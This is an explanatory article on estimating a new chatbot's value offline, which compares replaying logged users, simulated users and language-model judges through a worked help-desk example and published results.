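# Using language-model judges to score a new chatbot's multi-turn conversations

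## The problem of valuing an assistant that users have not met

Offline evaluation means estimating how well a new version of a system would serve its users before any user has tried it. For a chatbot, evaluators usually have a log of conversations between people and an older version, which shows only how well the older version served those people. Since about 2023, many teams have therefore had the new version produce its own conversations and used a large language model to grade them.

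The direct way to value a new assistant is a live experiment, in which a company randomly assigns real users to the old or new version and compares the results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, treat such experiments as the standard for launch decisions on the assistant they study at Meta. But each experiment takes seven days to produce a result, and teams there have more candidate versions than experiment slots. Live tests also put users at risk by exposing them to an assistant that nobody has yet validated, as Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation*.

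### A help desk with a new version waiting

Suppose a broadband company has a log of 10,000 sessions with its help-desk assistant. A session is one whole conversation between a user and the assistant. Each session has six turns, and a turn is one user message followed by one reply. Each session also has a logged outcome, which is 1 if the user's problem was solved and 0 if not. The outcome is 1 for 6,200 of the sessions. In other settings, the logged outcome might be a star rating or a return visit.

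The company has built a new version that asks more diagnostic questions before it proposes a fix, and must decide whether to release it. We can treat each version as a policy, a rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply. The old version, which was running when the log was made, is the logging policy, π₀. The new version is the candidate policy, π₁.

Write Y for the outcome of a session. The value of a policy π is then

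V(π) = E[Y], averaged over sessions between users and π,

or in words, the average outcome if the company's users had talked to π. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, define the same quantity as the expected reward at the end of a conversation, with people playing the part of the environment. For the logging policy the estimate is simple arithmetic: V(π₀) is about 6,200/10,000, or 0.62. For the candidate there is nothing to average.

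V(π₁) is a counterfactual quantity. The customer who wrote in last Tuesday about a failing connection talked to π₀, so we did not observe how that customer would have got on with π₁. Logging another million sessions with π₀ would give the 0.62 figure to several decimal places but leave V(π₁) as uncertain as before.

### Why a session is harder than a single reply

If the assistant answered one question and stopped, only the outcome would be missing. The user wrote the question before seeing a reply, so it doesn't depend on which version answers. The company could therefore give π₁ all 10,000 recorded questions and grade its answers.

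In a session, most of the user's messages are missing too. Tennenholtz and colleagues write the probability of a whole session as a product over turns, with one factor for the user and one for the assistant:

P(session) = ∏ₜ P(user message t | history) × π(reply t | history, user message t)

The user's factor is the same function of the conversation history for every policy, because people respond to what is on their screen. But that history includes everything the assistant has said, so users will send different messages to a different assistant.

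Suppose a customer reports that the connection drops every evening, and both π₀ and π₁ begin by asking for the router model. The customer gives it. In the log, π₀ then tells the customer to restart the router, and the customer's third message is "did that, still drops". π₁ would instead have asked whether the fault also appears over a cable. The recorded third message does not answer that question, and nobody knows what the customer would have typed. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the equivalent case for coding agents. A user rebukes an agent for committing a code change too early, and the rebuke makes no sense as a reply to a new agent that waited.

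The mismatch grows with each turn. Suppose π₁'s reply matches the logged one in substance 80% of the time at every turn, which is an invented and generous figure. The user's sixth recorded message follows five replies, so it would still fit in only about a third of sessions (0.8⁵).

Ignoring the fact that these users never met the new assistant can make scores misleading, not just noisy. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined the usual benchmark score on MultiWOZ, a corpus in which one person played a booking system and another played the customer. The score is computed on pseudo-dialogues that combine the corpus's user messages with the new system's replies. They then had paid users hold 400 conversations with each of four systems. The system with the highest benchmark success rate (94.8%) met its users' goals in 63%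 of conversations, while the one with the lowest (67.2%) met them in 91%. Across the four, the correlation between benchmark and human success was −0.46. A score that correlates negatively with human success is a poor basis for a release, though four systems are few and the top scorer on the benchmark had been trained to maximize that score.

### Conversations, scores and the link to outcomes

To estimate V(π₁) without live users, the company needs conversations with π₁, scores for those conversations, and reason to believe the scores reflect whether users' problems were solved. Any of the three can be flawed even if the other two are sound.

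The conversations can be unlike anything π₁'s users would produce. They often come from a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, and Tennenholtz and colleagues describe how such a model can reproduce the effects of the old assistant. Suppose users in the log grew frustrated because the old assistant gave unhelpful answers, and someone trains a simulator on those sessions under the label "frustrated user". When prompted to play a frustrated user, the simulator will produce angry messages even if the new assistant answers perfectly, so the new assistant is blamed for the old one's faults.

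The scores come from the judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade conversations. They are wrong when the judge misreads the conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents that call software tools during a dialogue, compares its judge with human annotators using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. The κ was 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task, and a weighted version was 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. The judge read the same text as the annotators but still disagreed with them fairly often, and more so on the vaguer questions.

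Even a faultless reading of a transcript may not reveal how things turned out. When a customer writes "thanks, I'll try that tonight", the text doesn't show whether the connection holds that evening. The company wants to know whether it does, and the measurement that captures this, here the solved mark, is called a trusted label. Where no user outcome is available, an expert's rating often serves as the trusted label. The judge's score is a surrogate, a cheap measurement used in place of the trusted label.

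Dialogue-quality scores can be a poor guide to task completion, even before real users are involved. In *ToolTurns*, agents' rankings by dialogue quality and by completed tasks had a correlation of only 0.23.

Li and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way for their own system, which uses a classifier trained to predict whether a user will return within six hours, instead of a prompted judge. They ask whether that label represents the product outcome, whether the classifier responds to real differences in candidates' behaviour, and whether the test cases and the way they are aggregated preserve the differences that a live experiment would find. They warn that refining the later steps cannot repair a wrong label, which seems right.

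### Ranking two policies and saying how good one is

If the company must run either π₀ or π₁ and the two cost the same, it only needs to know which has the higher value. But it needs a number on the scale of real outcomes if it has promised a regulator that at least 65% of sessions will end in a solution, or if it wants to know whether the gain justifies doubling its computing bill.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) distinguishes between ranking policies and estimating a policy's absolute value. A ranking is still correct if errors in the scores don't change the order of the policies. Estimating a policy's absolute value requires its converted scores to be right on average.

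Suppose the judge passes 74% of π₀'s sessions and 81% of π₁'s. According to the log, π₀'s actual rate is 62%, so the judge overrates it by 12 points. If the judge also overrates π₁ by 12 points, π₁'s actual rate is 69%. The judge then ranks the two versions correctly, and the company can calculate π₁'s actual rate by adding the judge's 7-point gap to the known 62%. But suppose π₁ writes longer, warmer replies and the judge overrates it by 20 points. Then π₁'s actual rate is 61%, slightly worse than that of the version it would replace, and the judge's ranking is wrong. The company can't tell from the log which case it is in, because the log shows the judge's error only on π₀.

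Ranking is the easier task, but it can still go wrong. Li and colleagues checked their offline predictions against live experiments on 113 pairs of versions. The raw classifier score gave a definite prediction for 72 pairs, but for 31 of them the live result was significantly in the opposite direction. All 31 reversals involved versions from different capability tiers, where one might expect differences to be easiest to see. A formula that combined the score with other facts known before launch, most importantly the tier, gave 75 definite predictions with no reversals. It had no established advantage over the raw score on pairs from the same tier.

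### Estimating human scores before prompted judges

Researchers were estimating V(π) from logged dialogues before anyone thought to ask a chatbot for a grade. ENIGMA, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the human ratings already in the log and averages them with unequal weights:

estimate of V(π₁) = Σ ζᵢrᵢ / Σ ζᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rating of logged conversation i, and ζᵢ is the ratio of how often that conversation would arise under the candidate to how often it arises in the log. A conversation that the candidate would rarely have therefore gets little weight. The usual way to compute such importance weights is to divide the candidate's probability of giving each reply by the logging policy's, but the logging policy's probabilities are often unavailable, particularly when the log mixes several systems. ENIGMA instead learns this ratio directly through an optimization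 that needs only the logged conversations and a sample of what the candidate would say at each point in them. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, encodes the text for this calculation but does not rate its quality.

In the main test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 flight-booking agents and scored them. Jiang and colleagues then estimated each agent's score from the other 23 agents' logs. The correlation between the estimates and the real scores averaged 0.96 across three measures of success. It was 0.73 for the rival method, which trained a model of the customer and had it talk to the agent. The gap was wider among the better agents, which are the ones a team is usually choosing between, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.37.

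That accuracy depended heavily on the log. The 24 agents were similar to one another, having been trained on different portions of one corpus with different settings. The corpus, about 400,000 conversations between human sellers and customers, was unsuitable as a log because human sellers almost always book the right ticket, so their conversations show little of how an agent fails. On a second set of 29 agents built for casual chat, the average correlation was 0.97 with the full log and 0.65 when the logs of agents similar to the one being tested were removed. This is discouraging for the help desk because its candidate differs from the logging policy in asking questions that seldom appear in the log.

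Lubis and colleagues (2022) used offline critics instead. A critic is a network that predicts how a conversation will end, given the conversation so far and a proposed reply; theirs is also given the customer's goal. In training on logged conversations, the prediction at the last turn should match the recorded success or failure. At each earlier turn, it should match the critic's own discounted prediction for the next turn, computed with the candidate's reply in place of the recorded one. The history always comes from the corpus, so it never contains a user message answering something that nobody said. The candidate's value is the critic's average prediction over the opening states of the test conversations.

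The critic scores had a correlation of 0.755 with human success across the same four systems, compared with −0.46 for the spliced benchmark. The scores were useless as absolute values because they ran from 49 to 52 on a scale of 100, while human success ran from 55% to 91%. The critic also scored the system with the lowest human success rate slightly above one whose rate was eight points higher. The method could learn from conversations between humans, which ENIGMA could not, but it needed outcome labels and a new critic for every system. In the same trial, success rates with a rule-based simulated user had a correlation of 0.99 with human success, but somebody had to build that simulator for the domain.

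### Why prompted judges took over

Both methods belong to a tradition of assuming that nobody can run the candidate. Landesberg and Narayan observe that language models reverse the economics, because generating text is cheap and trusted labels are expensive. A team that can produce ten thousand fresh replies from π₁ overnight has less reason to rely on estimates from π₀'s old ones, but it lacks people to read the new replies.

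Dialogue researchers had tried training models for that job. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, note that these models generalized poorly to dialogues unlike their training data, whereas a model tuned to follow instructions can rate a whole dialogue for coherence or overall quality when prompted. Their evidence on whole dialogues is weaker than it appears, because GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings for five of the six datasets. The most influential result came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 also gave reasons for its judgments and did not need a log of rated conversations.

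Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, continue the older approach of estimating a new agent's value purely from old trajectories, but they learn a model of the environment because importance weights grow exponentially with session length. Weighting remains workable when the agent has few choices. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied it to a health coach's decisions about which tool to call and whether to answer briefly or at length. They had 280 rated turns from seven users, evaluated each turn separately, and explicitly did not claim an unbiased estimate of value over a long conversation.

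ENIGMA averaged scores from a log of conversations that people had rated, so its results were already on the same scale as the score it was estimating. A prompted judge doesn't need that log, but its scores don't come from users, so the team must establish for itself how they relate to outcomes. This may be why teams with deployed agents have been slower to rely on judges than the research literature might suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on evaluation with a human in the loop, with language-model judges as a supplementary check.

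## Producing the conversations to be judged

The judge needs whole conversations with the candidate policy, and the log contains none. The help-desk team can keep part of each logged session and generate the rest. Keeping more of the log preserves more of what real customers wrote, but gives π₁ less influence over the conversation than it would have in use.

### Replacing only the final reply

The procedure that takes the least compute replaces only the last reply of each logged session. The team deletes that reply, gives π₁ everything before it, including π₀'s earlier replies, asks for one new reply, and passes the result to the judge. For 10,000 sessions, this takes 10,000 generated replies. Every customer message still fits what came before it because the earlier conversation is unchanged.

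The procedure measures how well π₁ would finish a conversation that π₀ had conducted. This measure is narrow for the help desk because it leaves out π₁'s main novelty, the diagnostic questions it asks in the first few turns. By the sixth turn, π₀ has either found the fault or used up the customer's patience, and π₁ has to continue from there. The team could instead substitute π₁'s reply at each of the six turns separately, for a total of 60,000 replies, so that its early questions are judged too. The judge would then grade how sensible each question looks without seeing whether the answer led to a fix.

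The inherited text also affects how good the new reply is. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tested this on chatbots that role-play a character in a story. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and kept the user's messages and the plot fixed. For the character's side, they used the original text, an improved rewrite and a degraded rewrite. Four chatbots continued each version from several points. Compared with the original history, the improved one raised their average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the degraded one lowered it by about 0.13. These shifts are modest and come from only five conversations, but they mean that a chatbot gets some credit or blame for text it did not write, which in the help desk's case always comes from π₀.

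### Replaying the logged user

In replay, the team sends π₁ the customer's first recorded message and keeps π₁'s reply. The team then sends the second recorded message, regardless of π₁'s reply, and continues this way to the end of the session. This takes six generated replies per session and no second model.

Suppose a logged session opens with "internet's been slow since Monday". π₀ told the customer to restart the router, and the customer wrote "done, no change". π₀ then offered an engineer's visit, and the customer replied "Thursday's fine, thanks". In the replay, π₁ responds to the opening message by asking whether every device is slow or only one. The next recorded message is "done, no change", which doesn't answer the question. π₁ asks again in simpler words, and the next recorded message is "Thursday's fine, thanks", although π₁ hasn't offered an appointment.

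The judge might fail π₁ for never finding the fault, or pass it because the customer signed off happily, so the score for a single session can be too low or too high. Across many sessions, though, replay is biased against a candidate that asks more questions than the logging policy did, because the extra questions use up turns without getting answers. Replay can also inflate a candidate's score. If π₀ asked for the account number in its second reply, the customer's next message will contain the number even if π₁ didn't ask for it.

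If the team discards the sessions in which the recorded messages stop making sense, it loses the sessions in which π₁ behaves differently from π₀, and that difference is what the team wants to evaluate.

### Letting a simulated user react

To use a simulated user, the team first writes a scenario for each session, with the customer's problem, the facts the customer could supply and perhaps a writing style. A language model receives the scenario and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. π₁ receives only the conversation and writes the reply. The two alternate until the simulated customer leaves or the session reaches a turn limit.

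When π₁ asks which devices are slow, the simulated customer can now answer. But π₀ never asked, so the log often doesn't record which devices were slow, and either the scenario's author or the simulator has to invent the answer. If the simulator always invents a helpful answer, diagnostic questions will look more productive than they are.

Simulation costs more than replay but is still cheap. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements change or conflict mid-conversation. The conversations average 9.1 turns, and each takes about 9 calls to the model under test and 17 to the simulator. Running 12 models through the benchmark cost about $300, or roughly five cents a conversation. That figure excludes writing the scenarios, judging the results, and calls to two of the tested models, which ran on local machines. At a similar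 rate, simulating 10,000 help-desk sessions would cost around $500.

Getting a language model to stick to its scenario when it plays the user takes some engineering. In TurnFlow, one model call reads the assistant's last reply and notes what it asked, what it got right and what it missed. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a fact or going on to the next topic, and another call writes the user's message. Chen and colleagues checked 40 conversations by hand and found that 35 carried out the intended test. When they fixed the user's moves in advance, 14 of 40 did. When they gave a model the whole scenario and let it decide what to reveal, only 3 did, often because the simulated user ended the conversation before making the request that the scenario was building towards. These counts measure how well the simulator followed its scenario, not how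 closely it resembled a real customer.

### One set of cases under four procedures

Chen and colleagues compared the procedures on the same 200 cases, each scored pass or fail on the assistant's final response. They added a fourth procedure, fixed disclosure, which uses templates instead of a language model to release the scenario's facts turn by turn.

| Procedure | What the tested model responds to | Pass rate |
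|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | A complete history written beforehand | 32.5% |
| Replay | User messages frozen from an earlier conversation | 35.0% |
| Reactive simulated user | Messages written in response to its own replies | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | Scenario facts in set wording and order | 43.5% |

Fixed disclosure makes the tested model's job easier, because templates state every fact plainly and on time, whereas the simulated user sometimes leaves facts out, rephrases them or mentions them at an awkward moment. The 43.5% should therefore not be read as the most accurate figure. The 36.5% can't be taken as the true figure either, because the comparison included no real users.

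The other three rates lie within four points of one another, or eight cases out of 200. The second half of the experiment suggests that replacing final replies to save money is not justified, although a team that looked only at these averages might conclude that it was.

For a given scenario, Chen and colleagues looked for one model that had passed and another that had failed in its own conversation with the reactive user. When they replayed the user messages from the passing conversation to the model that had failed, 45.8% of failures became passes. Replaying the user messages from the failed conversation to the model that had passed turned 54.2% of passes into failures. The effect was larger when they gave a model the other model's entire history, including its replies, and asked only for a final response. In that case, 62.5% of failures became passes and 60.4% of passes became failures.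 When a model reused its own conversation, 3.6% of verdicts changed when the user messages were replayed, and none changed when the model wrote only the final response.

Every pair in the experiment began with a disagreement, so we can't conclude from these percentages that borrowed histories would alter half of all verdicts. If each control reused the same conversation that had produced the verdict, the controls also leave out the ordinary variation between two fresh conversations with the same model, which could account for some of the change in verdicts. Still, the gap between 3.6% and about 50% is large, and the verdicts moved towards the source model in both directions.

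That two-way movement may explain why the averages were so close. When the borrowed conversations come from both strong and weak models, gains and losses tend to cancel. The help desk's log has no such mixture because π₀ produced every session. If verdicts move towards the source model, the estimate of V(π₁) moves towards V(π₀), and the company may well miss a real improvement or a real decline.

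### Simulators that learn from how sessions ended

How the old assistant's conversations turned out can still influence a simulated user that doesn't reuse the old assistant's text, as happened with the "frustrated user" simulator described earlier. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this error look-ahead bias. The "frustrated user" label comes from reading a logged session to the end, so it contains information about replies that come after the message the simulator is writing.

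Their numerical example is a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The logging policy recommended each equally often, so the share of logged sessions that ended in a purchase was

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Suppose someone trains a simulator on these sessions, with each labelled "bought" or "left", and draws the labels for simulated customers at the rate found in the log. Half the simulated customers are labelled as buyers, and they buy regardless of what the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always recommends the better item would succeed with 80% of real customers, but the simulation would give it 50%, the same as an assistant that always recommends the worse item. A help-desk simulator built the same way, with "solved" as its label, would give every candidate 62%.

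The mismatch also compounds over a session. For each turn t, define a ratio ρₜ. Its numerator is the probability that a real user with the given label would send message t when talking to the candidate, and its denominator is the simulator's probability of sending it. The product over a session of T turns,

W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T,

is the weight that would correct a simulated session for the difference. Over simulated sessions, W averages 1. If the variance of each ρₜ, given the conversation so far, is at least η, then every turn multiplies the average of W² by at least 1 + η. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

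Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1.

If η were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound would be about 2 for six turns and 8 for twelve. A few simulated sessions would then dominate any corrected estimate. Improving the simulator's writing wouldn't help, because the mismatch comes from the label and would remain even if the simulator reproduced the logged users perfectly. The bound assumes that the label stays informative about the assistant at every turn, which is truer of some labels than others.

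Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is to condition the simulator only on what was settled before the conversation began, such as the fault the customer is reporting, their contract and their level of patience. An impatient customer may then become frustrated with a bad assistant and stay calm with a good one. Another is to have the simulator use the conversation so far to generate a state at every turn, such as the user's mood or current aim, and then write a message to match. A team that insists on whole-session labels can train the simulator with a description of each assistant, such as its system prompt, so that the simulator learns how a label's meaning varies with the assistant. This depends on the simulator generalizing to an assistant it was not trained on.

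Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the latter two remedies on conversations in which people shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles, four of which did not appear in the simulators' training data. With a terse assistant, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulator trained on whole-session labels wrote 25.4, and one with per-turn states and a description of the assistant wrote 11.8. As a stand-in for the variance of W, they measured the variance of the user's total word count across sessions. The standard simulator's variance was 1.76 times the human variance in two-turn sessions and 7.19 times in sessions of six or more turns. For the longest sessions, the ratio was 1.44 with per-turn states alone and 1.07 with both remedies.

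The results were more mixed on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a general assistant. A simulator trained on whole-session summaries averaged 7.37 turns per conversation, while one with per-turn states averaged 4.78, much closer to the 4.31 of real conversations. But per-turn states barely raised the share of conversations in which simulated users refined a request step by step, from 28.7% to 30.2%, compared with 48.4% for real users.

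### How simulated users differ from people

A simulator without look-ahead bias can still behave unlike any customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and retail requests with software tools. They gave 451 people the instructions normally given to a simulated user. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks. They all talked to the same assistant and filled in a survey afterwards. Zhou and colleagues then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

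They combined the comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover habits: style, the amount of information per message, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For each habit they took the rate M in simulated messages and the rate H in human ones, and computed

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For instance, polite wording appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 48. Of the other two parts, one compares the assistant's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other compares the survey ratings.

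The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Simulators tended to supply details before the assistant needed them, and when something went wrong, they politely tried another approach where people complained. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote and 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote. All this made the assistant's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

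For the help desk, simulated customers' patience matters more than their general politeness. π₁ asks more questions than π₀, and some real customers will give up rather than answer a fourth question. If simulated customers answer every question, the simulation will be biased towards π₁, whereas replay would be biased against it.

Describing the differences to the simulator may not remove them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and success rates matched less closely. They treat this as a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out prompting as a solution.

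The choice of simulator also affects the assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same assistant on 115 τ-bench retail tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. In TurnFlow, a similar change moved no tested model's pass rate by more than four points, probably because fixed rules chose the user's moves and the language model only interpreted the replies and wrote the user's messages.

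Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the assistant had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so the simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%. With American participants, the overall rate was close to that, at 45.2%, but the rates at individual difficulty levels differed more. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The average gap across the levels was 15.1 points. Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, since success rates on tasks chosen for five failures out of five usually rise when the tasks are repeated.

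That explanation doesn't account for the differences between groups of users. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company whose customers resemble the second group would get a less accurate forecast from the same simulation, and it couldn't tell this from the simulated transcripts.

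Simulated users can also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users to judge who was at fault. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the human conversations, the failure began with the user, who might misread the task or complete only part of it. A team that studied only the simulated failures would see too few of the misunderstandings that a good help desk has to handle.

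### Evidence that simulation can work

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging comparison with human ratings. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine assistants, on mathematics tutoring and document writing, and the workers rated the assistants. Simulated users then held conversations on the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. To compare the two sets of ratings, Dou and colleagues averaged each set within 27 groups, where a group combined one assistant with one level of difficulty or one type of document.

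The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents when a basic prompt asked the simulator to reason before writing. Adding a profile of the individual user, covering features such as message length, grammar and how the person gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles also cut the average length of simulated tutoring messages from 89.5 words to 23.5, closer to the human average of 15.5. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5.33 for a human tutoring session and $6.50 for a human writing session.

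The study also helps to roughly separate errors in the conversations from errors in the judging. When GPT-4o rated the human tutoring conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the workers' ratings. Replacing the people with profiled simulators lowered the correlation to 0.77, so most of the shortfall from perfect agreement was present even without simulation.

Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the finished human conversations, and Tennenholtz and colleagues cite their work as an example of the practice that causes look-ahead bias. A student's tendency to ask for clarification, for instance, depends partly on how clearly the tutor explained things. The correlations show that simulators can reproduce the ratings of people whose conversations are already available, but a team with a new candidate has such conversations only for the old assistant.

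Training a simulator on a service's own sessions can bring simulated outcomes much closer to real ones. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service conversations that counted as successful if the customer left contact details. Customers did so in 51.24% of the real test sessions. General-purpose models playing the same customers did so in 5.8% to 79.7% of sessions. The trained simulator's rate was 50.5%, and its outcome matched that of the corresponding real session 79.2% of the time. A version trained only to imitate the text of logged messages left contact details in about 12% of sessions. The rise from there to 50.5% came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the simulator when a whole conversation followed the course and ending of the logged one.

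All those sessions used the assistant that the company already had online, so the 50.5% is evidence about that assistant. A more relevant test for a new candidate compared seven assistants. People played customers in 100 situations, and the resulting ranking of the assistants by conversion rate had a correlation of 0.955 with the simulator's ranking. That is a strong result for comparing versions, although the people had no purchase of their own at stake.

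Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of five users, on roughly 1,000 labelled messages per user. A model judge was shown pairs of messages, one from the human and one from the simulator, and asked to pick the human's. It picked the simulator's 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. It picked messages from a model prompted with a written profile only 24% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested four ready-made simulators that others had trained to act like users. These did poorly, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to weak instruction-following. The difference suggests that a team should train a simulator on its own users' conversations if it has enough of them.

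### What speaks for each procedure

Final-reply substitution is suited to testing how a chatbot responds at a particular point in a conversation. If the help desk wants to know how π₁ responds when a customer demands a refund after a failed repair, it can use logged messages from real customers in that situation, with their spelling and temper intact. A simulated customer would probably be more polite. The procedure is also enough when the new version differs from the old one only in how it closes a conversation.

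Replay is defensible when the user's messages hardly depend on the replies, as when someone works through a prepared list of questions. It can also work when the change to the assistant is small. The team can check this quickly by sampling replayed sessions and counting how often the next recorded message makes sense as an answer to π₁'s reply. If it usually does, replay provides real user messages with little effort. The help desk's candidate asks questions, so the recorded messages usually won't fit its replies.

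π₁'s questions can change the conversation only if the user reacts to them, so simulation is the best choice for a candidate that changes the course of the conversation. The team should first run the simulator with π₀, whose true success rate is known to be 62%. A simulated rate far from 62% would rule the simulator out. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shop simulator in the look-ahead example would reproduce the 50% in its log exactly and still fail to detect any improvement. The test is more informative if the company has outcomes for several past versions and can check whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

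It is also worth paying people to hold some conversations with π₁. Paid testers don't have a real customer's problem, such as a broken connection, but they can refuse to answer a fourth question. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly by simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds on a smaller set of human conversations that includes easier and harder tasks from every domain. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, 300 human conversations would cost between $1,600 and $2,000.

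## Setting up the judge: what it sees, what it scores and how scores are combined

Once the help desk has sessions with π₁, the team has to write the judge's prompt, which determines what the judge reads, whether it grades one session or compares two, and what kind of grade it returns. The team must then combine the grades into one number per assistant. These choices can change which assistant ranks higher, even with the same transcripts and judge model.

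### What the judge reads

The smallest possible input is the last reply with no history. This can work well if a person has already read the conversation and decided what the judge should check. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 test conversations in which a good final reply depends on something earlier. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. When judges read the whole conversation and graded the final reply, they agreed with experienced human raters 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when they read only the final reply and answered a yes/no question that a person had written for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which uses written rubrics for spoken dialogue, reports a κ of up to 0.87 between judges and people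 over 1,712 gradings.

With the yes/no question, the judge doesn't have to recall the allergy itself. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that judges did badly without the question because the models available at the time failed more than half of these tests themselves. The researchers could write each question in advance because the conversation history was fixed. The help desk's simulated sessions unfold differently each time, but their scenarios are fixed. If a scenario specifies a faulty filter, the team can ask the judge whether each candidate traced the problem to the filter. The judge would need to see more than the last reply, since the assistant might have found the fault earlier.

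To grade a single turn, the judge usually needs the conversation up to that point. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scores each reply for fabricated claims using the dialogue from the first turn to that reply. Leaving out later turns keeps hindsight from affecting the score. For example, in a conversation about a failed internet connection, a judge shown a later turn that identifies a faulty cable might mark down a sensible early question about the router.

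The layout of the history matters too. Zheng and colleagues found this in 2023 when they designed the prompts for MT-Bench, a set of questions with one follow-up each. When they split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply, and in the one example they give, it graded an answer against the wrong text. Putting both complete conversations in one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced the problem. They give no error rate, and newer models may handle split prompts better, but any judge needs to see the previous response to grade a reply to "rewrite your previous response".

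Giving the judge more of the conversation history isn't always better. *Raincheck* (2026), which tests a faster way of running models that discuss images and video, changes the judge's input depending on what is being scored. To score the quality of a continuing dialogue, the judge gets the assistant's earlier replies and a reference answer. To compare two answers to the current question, it gets no earlier turns. To apply a checklist to one answer, it gets only the answer and the checklist.

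If the assistant uses tools, the judge also needs their results. In *ToolTurns*, each dialogue contains an initial request and two follow-ups, and the judge of task completion sees only the tool results for the request it is grading. If an assistant correctly reuses a fact it looked up for the first request, the judge may therefore treat that fact as unsourced. All nine models had lower completion rates on the second follow-up than on the initial request, by 2.1 to 16.2 points, and nobody has established how much of this decline comes from the missing tool results. The help desk should give the judge the line test results from every earlier turn.

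Giving the judge reference facts helps when it might accept a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when they prompted it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own but misjudged them when shown a flawed answer. In a simulated help-desk session, the scenario's true fault can serve as the reference.

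Some judges also receive facts about the user. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) supplies a profile, a memory of the user and the task context, because the judge must estimate how satisfied a particular person would be. The help desk needs these facts less if it only wants to know whether the connection works.

### One session at a time or two side by side

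Pointwise judging gives each session its own score. The team can average the scores, add another candidate later without regrading the first, and compare π₀'s average with its known success rate of 62%. Pairwise judging produces a win rate instead. If π₁ won 58% of its comparisons with π₀, the team still wouldn't know how many problems π₁ solves. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, since ten assistants make 45 pairs.

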